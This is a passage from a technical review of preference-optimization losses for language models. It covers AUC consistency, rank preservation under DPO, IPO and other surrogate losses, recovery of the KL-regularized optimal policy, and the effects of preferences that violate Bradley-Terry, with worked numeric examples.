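More than a decade before DPO, researchers studied the same structure in the problem of maximizing the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counted as one half. To maximize it, a learner minimizes a surrogate loss of the score difference over pairs of positive and negative examples.

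Let $\xi(z)$ be the probability that example $z$ is positive. If we draw a positive and a negative example independently, they are a winner and a loser in the sense of Pukdee and colleagues, so the pairs follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log\frac{\xi}{1-\xi}$. Results about AUC therefore apply to preference learning with independently drawn winners and losers.

Scoring functions are flexible enough to minimize the 0-1 loss in this problem. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* distinguishes them from general ranking rules, which can use both examples together, and notes that for positive and negative examples any increasing function of $\xi$ is an optimal score. This does not settle whether minimizing a *surrogate* over scores leads to such a function.

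*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) shows that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a loss to be consistent with AUC. A loss is consistent if AUC always approaches its maximum as the expected loss approaches its minimum over scores. Gao and Zhou prove that, for the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses, scores cannot in general reach the best output on every pair. They can for the logistic and exponential losses, because the log-odds of a pair are a difference of two terms, one for each example. Both losses are consistent with AUC.

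The hinge loss is not consistent in this setting. Gao and Zhou's counterexample has three equally common examples with $\xi_1<\xi_2<\xi_3$, and requires that $2\xi_2<\xi_1+\xi_3$ and $2\xi_1>\xi_2+\xi_1\xi_3$. The values 0.5, 0.55 and 0.7 satisfy both conditions. If each outcome is weighted by its frequency, the second example beats the first with weight 0.275 and loses to it with weight 0.225. The third beats the first with weight 0.35 and loses to it with weight 0.15, and beats the second with weight 0.315 and loses to it with weight 0.165.

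Scores of 0, 0 and 1 give a total hinge loss of $0.50+0.30+0.33=1.13$. Separating the first two examples raises the total to $0.45+0.45+0.33=1.23$ with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and to $0.45+0.30+0.48=1.23$ with scores of 0, 1 and 1. Raising only the second score slightly from the tie lowers the loss on its pair with the first example by 0.05 per unit, but raises the loss on its pair with the third by 0.15 per unit. The tie minimizes the total hinge loss, so two examples that should have different ranks get the same score. The four-response case ends in a tie for the same reason when all its pairs are equally common.

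Gao and Zhou also show that a loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with $\phi'(0)<0$. The truncated quadratic loss meets these conditions, even though scores cannot produce the output that minimizes it on every pair. The hinge loss fails them only because it has a kink at 1, and smoothing the kink makes it consistent.

Their proof also works, with small changes, for Bradley-Terry preferences between two responses drawn from one distribution $\mu$. At the minimum, the upward and downward pulls on each response's score must balance:

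$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\Big[\eta(y,y')\,\big|\phi'(s(y)-s(y'))\big|-\eta(y',y)\,\big|\phi'(s(y')-s(y))\big|\Big]=0.$$

Suppose $a$ has a higher true reward than $b$ but no higher score. Then $a$ wins more often than $b$ against every opponent and loses less often. Because $\phi$ is convex and the score of $a$ is no higher, each win pulls that score up at least as strongly as it would pull up the score of $b$, and each loss pulls it down no more strongly. Since $\phi'(0)<0$, the net upward pull on $a$ is strictly greater than that on $b$. But both net pulls must be zero, which is a contradiction.

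This argument requires $a$ and $b$ to be compared with the same opponents equally often. In the four-response example they are not, so the truncated quadratic loss reverses their order even though it is consistent with AUC. A consistency theorem for a loss applies to preference data only if the data satisfy the theorem's sampling assumption.

The squared loss needs a separate proof because it rises again beyond a margin of 1. *One-Pass AUC Optimization* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2013) solves the linear equations for the scores that minimize this loss and finds that $s_i-s_j$ equals $\xi_i-\xi_j$ times a positive factor. Minimizing the squared loss therefore also gives the correct ranking when winners and losers are independent.

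Results for more general ranking problems are more negative. Duchi and colleagues (2010) showed that the logistic, exponential and hinge losses can all be inconsistent when ranking a set of items from weighted preference graphs, even when there is little noise. Calauzènes and colleagues (2012) proved that no convex surrogate of the scores is calibrated for the number of misordered pairs if every distribution of preferences is possible. Both results allow preferences that violate Bradley-Terry, so they don't contradict the success of the logistic loss here.

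### A theorem on rank preservation

Nishimori and colleagues offer a much simpler guarantee for preference optimization. Their Theorem 2 states that if a loss is classification-calibrated, then the score function that minimizes its expected value is rank-preserving. It has two assumptions:

1. More than half of raters prefer one response to another exactly when its true reward is higher.
2. The data compare every pair of responses with positive probability.

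They also take the set of responses to be finite and assume that an exact minimizer exists.

The four-response example with $w=0.1$ satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. Bradley-Terry implies the assumption about majorities, every pair has positive weight, and the squared and hinge losses are both calibrated and have exact minimizers over scores. But both minimizers rank $b$ above $a$, so the theorem is false as stated.

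The error is that the proof treats two different minimums as the same. Nishimori and colleagues restrict the model to score differences and define the optimal risk as the lowest risk over score functions. They then apply the calibration theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, in which the minimum is over all functions of a pair of responses. For the squared loss in the example, the minimum over score functions is higher by 0.0019. A score function can therefore reach the lowest risk among score functions without reaching the minimum that the theorem requires.

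The theorem becomes correct with one further condition: *a single score function attains the optimum on every pair*. In symbols, with $R_\phi(s)$ for the expected loss of a score function,

$$\inf_s R_\phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_u C_\eta(u)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the pairs in the data. The proof is then short. No score function can do better than the optimum on any pair, so if one score function attains the optimum on every pair, every other minimizer must do so too. Otherwise it would have a higher loss on some pair, and that pair has positive weight. Calibration then gives each of these outputs the right sign. If the optimum is only a limit, the same conclusion holds for any sequence of score functions whose risk approaches it, provided that there are finitely many responses.

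The condition holds for the logistic loss under Bradley-Terry, because the best output on every pair is the gap between the true rewards. It also holds for the exponential and Savage losses, whose best outputs are a constant multiple of that gap. If a loss has a single finite best output on each pair, the condition can hold for all Bradley-Terry rewards only if that output is proportional to the reward gap, because no other outputs add up around every triangle.

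Sigmoid and ramp losses satisfy the condition differently, because they do not require a particular gap. The ramp loss, $\max(0,\min(1,\tfrac{1-m}{2}))$, falls from 1 to 0 as the margin $m$ rises from −1 to 1 and is flat outside that range, so any gap of at least 1 in the right direction is optimal. In the example, multiplying the true rewards by 10 gives scores of 21, 20, 10 and 0, which make the ramp loss optimal on all six pairs. The sigmoid loss approaches its optimum on every pair as the multiplier grows without bound.

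This holds for both losses without assuming Bradley-Terry. Majority preferences only have to be transitive, meaning that they follow some order of the responses, and the theorem's assumption about majorities already implies this. The result Nishimori and colleagues wanted is therefore correct for the two losses they use to train language models. However, it concerns the global optimum, and neither loss is convex.

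The hinge loss satisfies the condition when labels are deterministic, meaning that the better response wins every comparison. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 then give a margin of at least 1 on every pair and a total loss of zero. Gao and Zhou likewise find that the hinge loss is consistent with AUC when the class of every example is certain. Deterministic labels do not help the squared loss, because it is lowest when the margin is exactly 1 on every pair. When most of the data comes from the three original comparisons, it still puts $a$ near 1 and $b$ near 2.

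The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under Bradley-Terry, the squared loss preserves the ranking when both responses come from the same distribution, even though no single set of scores gives its best output on every pair. In an experiment close to this sampling scheme, Nishimori and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits at random, excluding pairs of equal digits, and generated Bradley-Terry labels with the digit as the reward. After training on 10,000 pairs without added noise, models identified the larger digit in 89.4% of test pairs with the hinge loss and 89.8% with the logistic loss. Random pairing compares each digit with nearly the same mix of other digits, so the experiment does not test the case in which the hinge loss reverses the order of responses.

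The language-model data in the same paper are less favorable. One dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, starts with four responses per prompt and keeps two based on GPT-4's ratings. Because the ratings affect which responses are compared, the guarantee for two draws from one distribution no longer applies. A squared or hinge loss might still rank these responses correctly, but calibration alone does not ensure it.

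## Which losses recover the KL-regularized optimal policy?

A correct ranking does not determine how much probability each response should get. A DPO-type method turns scores into a policy through $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, so the size of every score gap matters. We can see what each loss does to these gaps by assuming the most favorable conditions, in which raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, data are unlimited and compare every pair of responses, and the model can give each response any score.

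The logistic loss then recovers the true reward $r^*$ up to a constant, so DPO reaches $\pi_{r^*}$ at the intended $\beta$. More generally, a loss that passes the Bradley-Terry test with constant $c$ learns the scores $r^*/c$, and the resulting policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/(c\beta)}.$$

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and a loss is minimized when the implicit reward margin $m$ equals $1/c$ times the log-odds of the preference. The loss's global minimum is then the KL-regularized optimum for $c\beta$ instead of $\beta$. The exponential loss has $c=2$, so a developer who wants the optimum for $\beta$ has to train with $\beta/2$. The Savage loss in the form $1/(1+e^m)^2$ has $c=1$, so its global minimum is the same policy as DPO's.

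### Three responses, seven losses

This example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 3, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta=1$, and all pairs are compared equally often. The first response beats the second in 88% of their comparisons and the third in 95%, and the second beats the third in 73%. Minimizing each loss over scores gives the following policies.

| Loss | Learned scores | Policy | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Reward minus KL |
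|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | – | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.333 | 0 | 1.333 |
| Logistic, Savage | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2.646 | 0.574 | 2.071 |
| Exponential | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 2.117 | 0.193 | 1.924 |
| Hinge | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.240 | 0.266 | 1.974 |
| Squared | 1.011, 0.356, 0 | 0.531, 0.276, 0.193 | 1.869 | 0.090 | 1.779 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1.031, 0.366, 0 | 0.535, 0.275, 0.191 | 1.878 | 0.093 | 1.786 |
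| Sigmoid | gaps grow without bound | 1, 0, 0 (limit) | 3 | 1.099 | 1.901 |

The last column is the objective that RLHF maximizes. At the same $\beta$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is more than six times as large under the logistic loss as under the squared loss, so an experiment that compares losses at one $\beta$ largely compares regularization strengths.

Changing $\beta$ cannot make the squared loss recover the optimal policy exactly. The true gaps are 2 and 1, while the learned gaps are 0.655 and 0.356. Changing $\beta$ multiplies both learned gaps by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1.84 instead of 2. But $\beta=1/3$ gives the policy probabilities 0.842, 0.118 and 0.041, and its objective is within 0.0001 of the optimum. The hinge loss makes the two gaps equal, but at its best setting, $\beta\approx0.56$, the objective is only 0.008 below the optimum.

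For this prompt, tuning $\beta$ is almost as good as choosing the right loss. But every prompt has to use the same $\beta$. Suppose a second prompt's responses have rewards 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The squared loss gives learned gaps of about 0.099 and 0.050, half the true ones, so $\beta=1/2$ is the right correction. With the $\beta=1/3$ that worked for the first prompt, the gaps are about 50% too large.

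The hinge loss does worse on the second prompt. Minimizing it gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, so at $\beta=1$ the policy is 0.576, 0.212, 0.212, whereas the optimum is 0.391, 0.320, 0.289. The expected reward rises from 0.133 to 0.194, but the KL divergence is 0.123, so the regularized objective drops to 0.071, below that of the untrained reference. The hinge loss needs a smaller $\beta$ for the first prompt and a much larger one for the second. If a loss reverses the order of two responses, as the squared and hinge losses can when some pairs are rare, no positive $\beta$ restores the correct order.

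### IPO optimizes for something else

All this counts against IPO only if $\pi_{r^*}$ is the goal. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(\eta(y,y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of opponents and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. With $\Psi(\eta)=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ and Bradley-Terry preferences, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, and the objective is that of RLHF. IPO takes $\Psi(\eta)=\eta$. It maximizes the probability of beating an opponent from $\mu$, and its optimal policy is

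$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{B(y)/\tau},$$

with $B(y)$ the Borda score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO in the same way, as the RLHF objective with a win probability for the reward, taking the reference policy as the opponent.

When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, this policy minimizes the squared loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also show that the minimizer is unique if $\mu$ and the reference cover the same responses. The loss is a convex quadratic in the logits, and its only flat direction adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

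In the three-response example, $\beta=1$ corresponds to $\tau=1/2$. The squared-loss policy beats a uniform opponent 59.0% of the time, and its IPO score, the win rate minus half the KL divergence from the reference, is 0.545. DPO's policy wins more often, 71.9%, but moves so far from the reference that it scores only 0.432. The reference itself scores 0.5. The two methods optimize different objectives, and DPO's policy is the best of the three by RLHF's objective and the worst by IPO's.

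The argument for IPO's measure is that the log-odds scale gives too much weight to small changes near certainty. On that scale, raising a win probability from 95% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 84%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it is for someone who wants to please as many raters as possible, because the first change wins over 4 raters in a hundred and the second wins over 34. Someone who takes the Bradley-Terry rewards to measure how *good* the responses are will want the log-odds. A drawback of IPO's measure is that the target depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ supplies weaker opponents, all the good responses move toward a win rate of 1 and the gaps between them shrink, while Bradley-Terry rewards stay the same.

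### Unanimous raters

The more serious criticism of DPO is that its regularization stops working when all the labels on a pair agree. If $\eta=1$, the log-odds are infinite, and minimizing the logistic loss drives the losing response's probability to zero for every $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO with IPO on two responses with a uniform reference and unanimous raters. DPO gives the winner a probability of 1 at every regularization strength, while IPO gives it $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.993 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.62 for $\tau=1$, and approaches one half as $\tau$ grows.

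This can happen even when raters as a whole are not unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer $y_1$ and the dataset has three labels for the pair, all three favor $y_1$ with probability 0.51. If it has only one label, as is common, the sample is always unanimous. In a small simulation, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies over three responses, using one comparison of each pair and labels that formed a consistent order. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always producing the top response at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO had stayed closer to the reference policy when $\tau$ was larger.

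"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests why RLHF may suffer less than DPO in practice. RLHF's reward model has the same infinite targets, but developers regularize it and it underfits, so the rewards remain finite and the KL penalty in the second stage can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

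Tang and colleagues extend the diagnosis to the exponential and Savage losses, which also keep falling at large margins, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses share IPO's protection. But they argue that preferences in practice "are almost never deterministic", so the losses that keep falling should behave reasonably well too. This addresses the concern about raters, but in a sample with one label per pair, every preference still looks deterministic. DPO is protected there because a network cannot fit each label separately and because training stops. At a margin of 5, the slope of the logistic loss is below 0.01, so further growth is slow. The margin is then finite, but it depends on the learning rate and the length of the run as well as on $\beta$.

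*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which is too large for pairs that are nearly tied and too small for pairs with an obvious winner. This is right when each pair has only one label. With many labels per pair, the labels favoring the other response pull the fitted margin down, so it depends on $\eta$. With one label per pair, a model flexible enough to memorize the data would learn an infinite gap from DPO and a gap limited by the fixed target from IPO, and neither gap would show whether 55% or 99% of raters agreed. IPO has the advantage that its error is bounded, but both methods must generalize across pairs to recover $\eta$.

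### From preference probabilities back to rewards

Nishimori and colleagues conclude that a loss makes exact reward recovery possible if its minimizer determines the preference probability and the relation between probabilities and rewards is known. They list the logistic, squared and exponential losses as ones that estimate these probabilities.

For the squared loss, this holds if the model can output any number for each pair, but the reasoning fails when each response gets a single score. In the three-response example, the learned gap between the first two responses is 0.655. The inverse link $(1+u)/2$ converts this to a probability of 0.828, while the true probability is 0.881, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1.57 instead of 2. For the first and third responses, the inverse link converts the learned gap of 1.011 to 1.006. This exceeds 1, so it is not a valid probability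 and the Bradley-Terry reward gap is undefined.

Under Bradley-Terry, when both responses come from the same distribution, the Borda scores still determine the true rewards, because the optimum of the logistic loss depends on the preferences only through these scores. Recovering $r^*$ from squared-loss scores therefore requires solving a system of equations that involves every response to the prompt, which is feasible for three responses but not for all the responses a language model can generate.

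*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) explicitly assumes the missing condition, that a single policy in the model class minimizes the conditional risk on every pair. It measures other policies by their distance from this one. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry raters, the minimizing policy is the KL-regularized optimal policy, but with the squared loss this holds only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap. Each loss therefore recovers the optimal policy under its own model of the raters, and DPO has an advantage in the table because the labels were generated with the logistic model.

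They also show that if the expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the KL divergence from the benchmark to the learned policy is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The constant depends on how well the data cover the responses that the benchmark policy would produce, and on the curvature of the loss around its minimum, with more curvature giving a better bound. The squared loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, while that of the logistic loss is at most 1/4 and falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5. This favors IPO, but the two losses have different benchmarks on the same data, so the policy that is provably closer to its own benchmark is not necessarily the better one.

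### How much a correct ranking buys

A policy can improve on the reference without being optimal. By Theorem 1 of Nishimori and colleagues, if a learned reward $r$ is rank-preserving, its KL-regularized optimal policy $\pi_r$ has a higher expected true reward than the reference for every $\beta>0$, unless all responses are equally good. This follows from the covariance identity for the gain in expected reward, because the ratio $\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}=e^{r/\beta}/Z$ increases with $r$ and is therefore larger for responses with a higher true reward.

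The same proof works for any increasing function of $r^*$. Applied to the function that is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the proof shows that $\pi_r$ also produces responses with $r^*$ above the threshold more often than the reference does, as long as there are responses on both sides.

However, a policy that improves the expected reward can still be far from optimal. With true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the learned scores 0.003, 0.001 and 0 are rank-preserving, but at $\beta=1$ they raise the expected reward only from 1.333 to 1.335, while the optimal policy reaches 2.646. On the prompt with rewards 0.3, 0.1 and 0, learned scores of 300, 100 and 0 put practically all the probability on the best response. The expected reward rises from 0.133 to 0.3, but the KL divergence is 1.10 and the regularized objective falls to −0.80. This still counts as an improvement under the theorem, which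 doesn't account for how far the policy has moved from the reference. The KL penalty exists because the reward model may be unreliable far from the reference.

A policy can improve on the reference's expected reward even when its ranking is wrong. Nishimori and colleagues present their covariance proof as showing that improvement and correct ranking are equivalent, but it shows only that a correct ranking guarantees improvement, and the converse is false. In one counterexample, four responses have rewards 2.1, 2, 1 and 0, only three pairs are compared, the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$. The squared loss reverses the two best responses, yet its policy still raises the expected reward from 1.275 to about 1.54. Swapping two nearly equal responses reduces the expected reward only slightly, so the policy can still improve by making the bad responses less likely.

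### When DPO and RLHF coincide

With an unrestricted policy class, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the logistic loss has a minimizer, even if raters do not follow Bradley-Terry. Two papers relax the assumption about the policy class. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the methods agree under Bradley-Terry if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) instead assumes that the policy class consists exactly of the policies $\pi_r$ for rewards $r$ in the reward class. The paper proves that the methods agree for objectives with extra terms for corrupted labels and response length, but the same reasoning applies to plain DPO. Each $\pi_r$ has the same loss as its reward $r$,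 so minimizing over one class is the same as minimizing over the other, whether or not the classes contain the true reward or the optimal policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that a further condition is necessary. By their Theorem 3.5, the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

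The RLHF-optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In a measurement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated this condition.

The condition is not necessary, as shown by the earlier example in which the reference favors the worse response nine to one and 70% of raters prefer the better one. At $\beta=1$ the condition fails, because the reward gap of 0.85 is too small to offset the reference's log-odds of −2.2. Yet RLHF and DPO still agree exactly. Both multiply the better response's reference odds by 7/3, which gives it a probability of 0.206, so the worse response remains more likely under both.

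The error comes from treating each pair as having one fixed winner. Yang and colleagues argue in an appendix that the DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, so its optimum is infinite while RLHF's is finite. That is true of the loss on a single label, but when 30% of a pair's labels favor the other response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. If the labels are unanimous, DPO's margin grows without bound even on pairs that satisfy the condition, so the condition does not separate cases where DPO and RLHF agree from cases where they differ.

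The paper does identify a problem, but DPO and RLHF share it, because the KL-regularized optimum can itself favor rejected responses. It is less clear how serious the 45.5% figure is. In these data, the reward term on the right side of the condition averages 0.20 in magnitude, while the reference's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.7. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so differences in length alone can produce gaps that large. Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin for each pair to the DPO loss, with larger margins where the reference gives both responses low probability. This deliberately gives up the KL-regularized optimum to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

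### What happens in training

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared the six losses in their family on a summarization task, using models built in T5X. They trained for 20,000 steps at a range of $\beta$ values. Every 2,000 steps, an 11-billion-parameter preference model compared each policy's summaries with those of a fixed baseline. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks had similar heights and KL divergences. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second evaluation, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge, all the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their peaks were again similar.

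The direction of the difference in $\beta$ agrees with the three-response example, where the squared loss needs a smaller $\beta$ than the logistic loss to move equally far. The exponential loss fits less well. Its minimizer suggests it needs half the $\beta$ of the logistic loss, but both peaked around 10 in the first evaluation, though a coarse sweep could hide a factor of two. From the example, we would also expect similar peaks, since tuning $\beta$ repaired most of the damage there.

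Later results conflict on which loss is best. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss on summarization, and attributed this to the squared loss's curvature. In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported the opposite order for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to user questions, the length-controlled win rates were 25.1% for DPO, 20.4% for IPO and 15.1% for SLiC, compared with 13.5% before preference training. For their SLiC baseline, Yang and colleagues cite the original method of Zhao and colleagues, which has no reference policy inside the hinge, so SLiC's low score may not be due to the hinge.

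Nishimori and colleagues tested losses whose ideal policy is far from the KL-regularized optimum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one epoch on 20,000 pairs, with $\beta=0.1$ for every method, and had GPT-4o mini compare the model's answers with reference responses. Without added label noise, the win rates were as follows:

| Loss | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback Binarized |
|---|---|---|
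| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 63.3% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 61.2% |

At its global minimum, the sigmoid loss produces a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, at any $\beta$. One epoch of training from the reference policy ends far from that minimum. Over such a short run, the slope of the loss near a margin of zero may matter more than its minimizer. Even with a shared $\beta$, that slope is −1/2 for the logistic and ramp losses and −1/4 for the sigmoid. These win rates are therefore weak evidence about which loss recovers the optimal policy, though they show that a loss can fail to recover it and still train a competitive model.

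## What do the losses learn when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry?

The logistic loss recovers true rewards under the Bradley-Terry model because log-odds then add up from one response to the next. Real preferences may not have this property. For example, raters might prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, each with probability 0.6. These majorities rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third, but no rewards produce these probabilities under the model, because odds of 1.5 for each of the first two preferences would require odds of 2.25 for $a$ over $c$, or a probability of 0.69. If raters instead prefer $c$ to $a$ with probability 0.6, the majorities form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three.

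Let $f^*(y,y')=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ be the log-odds of a pair. For three responses, the curl is the sum

$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

which is zero if $f^*$ is a difference of scores. A probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.405, so the curl is $0.405+0.405-0.405=0.405$ in the transitive case and $3\times0.405=1.216$ in the cycle. Wills and colleagues define triangle-curl, $\mathcal I(f^*)$, as the mean square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from the comparison distribution. They prove that it is zero exactly when preferences almost surely follow Bradley-Terry.

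Pooling raters can produce a nonzero curl even when each rater follows Bradley-Terry and all agree on the order. Suppose that half of the raters have rewards 2, 1 and 0 for three responses, and the other half have rewards 6, 3 and 0. The two groups differ only in how reliably they choose the better response. The pooled probabilities are 0.842 for each adjacent pair and 0.939 for the outer pair, and the curl is 0.61. Language models that label preference data have a related problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that noise around a single ranking cannot explain the models' intransitive choices for any tested combination of model and dataset, even after controls for prompts, item labels and the order of the options.

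### How much loss the curl causes

Theorem 9 of Wills and colleagues bounds the excess logistic risk of the best score function in a class $\mathcal S$. It assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from one distribution and that no pair has unanimous raters. Write $\Delta_s(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$, and let $s^*(y)$ be the average log-odds of $y$ against a random opponent. Then

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(\Delta_s)-\mathcal L^*\ \le\ \frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac1{24}\,\mathcal I(f^*),$$

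where $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest risk over all functions of a pair. The constants come from three steps.

1. The second derivative of the conditional logistic risk is at most 1/4, so an output that misses the log-odds by $t$ costs at most $t^2/8$.
2. The log-odds split into the score difference $\Delta_{s^*}$ and a remainder that averages to zero against a random opponent. The remainder is orthogonal to every score difference, so the squared distance from a model to $f^*$ is its squared distance to $\Delta_{s^*}$ plus the mean square of the remainder.
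3. Scores have no curl, so all the curl comes from the remainder. When we square the sum of the remainders around a random triangle, the cross terms average to zero and leave three equal squares. The mean square of the remainder is therefore $\mathcal I(f^*)/3$, and $\frac18\times\frac13=\frac1{24}$. ∎

In the transitive case, the scores $s^*$ are 0.27, 0 and −0.27, and the remainder is 0.135 on each step around the triangle. In the cycle, all the scores are zero and the remainder is 0.405. If both responses in a pair come uniformly from the three, two in nine random triples contain three different responses, and the bound is close to the true minimum:

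| Preferences | Curl | $\mathcal I(f^*)$ | $\mathcal I(f^*)/24$ | Lowest excess risk with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 0.405 | 0.0365 | 0.00152 | 0.00146 |
| Cycle | 1.216 | 0.3288 | 0.0137 | 0.0134 |

Even when no choice of scores can remove the excess risk, the learned order can still be correct. In the transitive case, logistic training ranks all three responses correctly but gets the probabilities wrong, predicting 57% for the adjacent pairs and 63% for the outer one. In the cycle, it gives all three the same score, so DPO returns the reference policy unchanged.

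The theorem also gives a lower bound on the excess risk of $\frac{\delta^2}{6}\mathcal I(f^*)$ when the true and predicted probabilities all lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. For the cycle with $\delta=0.35$, this bound is 0.0067, half the true value. The bound is much weaker when some votes are lopsided. At $\delta=0.01$, its factor is 1/60,000, compared with 1/24 in the upper bound. Using $\delta(1-\delta)$ as the proof's lower bound on the curvature would close part of this gap by improving the factor to about 1/600.

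### What larger networks and more data can fix

A larger network can shrink only the approximation term, the distance between $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_{s^*}$. The curl term depends on the raters and on which responses they compare. No network that gives each response one score can reduce it, because the differences between those scores always have zero curl.

Wills and colleagues quantify this for ReLU networks. If $s^*$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha\le1$ and the input has $d$ dimensions, the approximation term falls in proportion to $(\text{depth}\times\text{width})^{-4\alpha/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. A large enough network can therefore make the term arbitrarily small, but the result does not guarantee a small term for networks of realistic size. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=1000$, doubling the width reduces the bound by only 0.3%. The lower bound applies only to networks whose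 scores stay within a fixed range, because otherwise predicted probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

With finite data, a third source of error appears. Let the network clip its scores to $[-B,B]$ and minimize the average loss on $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, its excess risk is at most the approximation term plus the curl term plus

$$8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{2n}},\qquad M=\log(1+e^{2B}).$$

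The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the class of networks can fit random signs. It usually grows with network size, so extra capacity can raise this term of the bound while lowering another, but it does not change the curl term.

These guarantees are loose at ordinary dataset sizes. With $B=5$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the square-root term alone is 0.086, more than six times the excess risk that the cycle causes. Through the calibration inequality, this term allows a shortfall in accuracy of 41 percentage points. The theorem separates the sources of error, but a developer can't use it to determine which source dominates in a given dataset.

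### The data decide which scores are closest

The excess logistic risk is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit the true probabilities exactly, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

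When Bradley-Terry holds, these weights don't affect the ideal solution, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses, but when it fails, they can determine the ranking. In the cycle, all three scores are equal only because all three pairs are equally common. If the data contain slightly fewer comparisons of $c$ with $a$, the learned order is $a$, $b$, $c$. If they instead contain slightly fewer comparisons of $a$ with $b$, the order is $b$, $c$, $a$. A developer can therefore make any of the three responses rank first by changing how often each pair is compared, even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

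In an experiment on synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could represent them exactly, but the closest scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to these scores in both versions, with root-mean-square errors of 0.098 for the original preferences and 0.073 for the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 for the original preferences and 0.066 for the altered ones. More data brought the learned rewards closer to these scores, but the scores themselves do not match the true probabilities in the altered version.

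Their test for whether scores can represent the data uses only pairs that appear in it. Let $P(y,y')$ be the probability that a random record has $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)}=\frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

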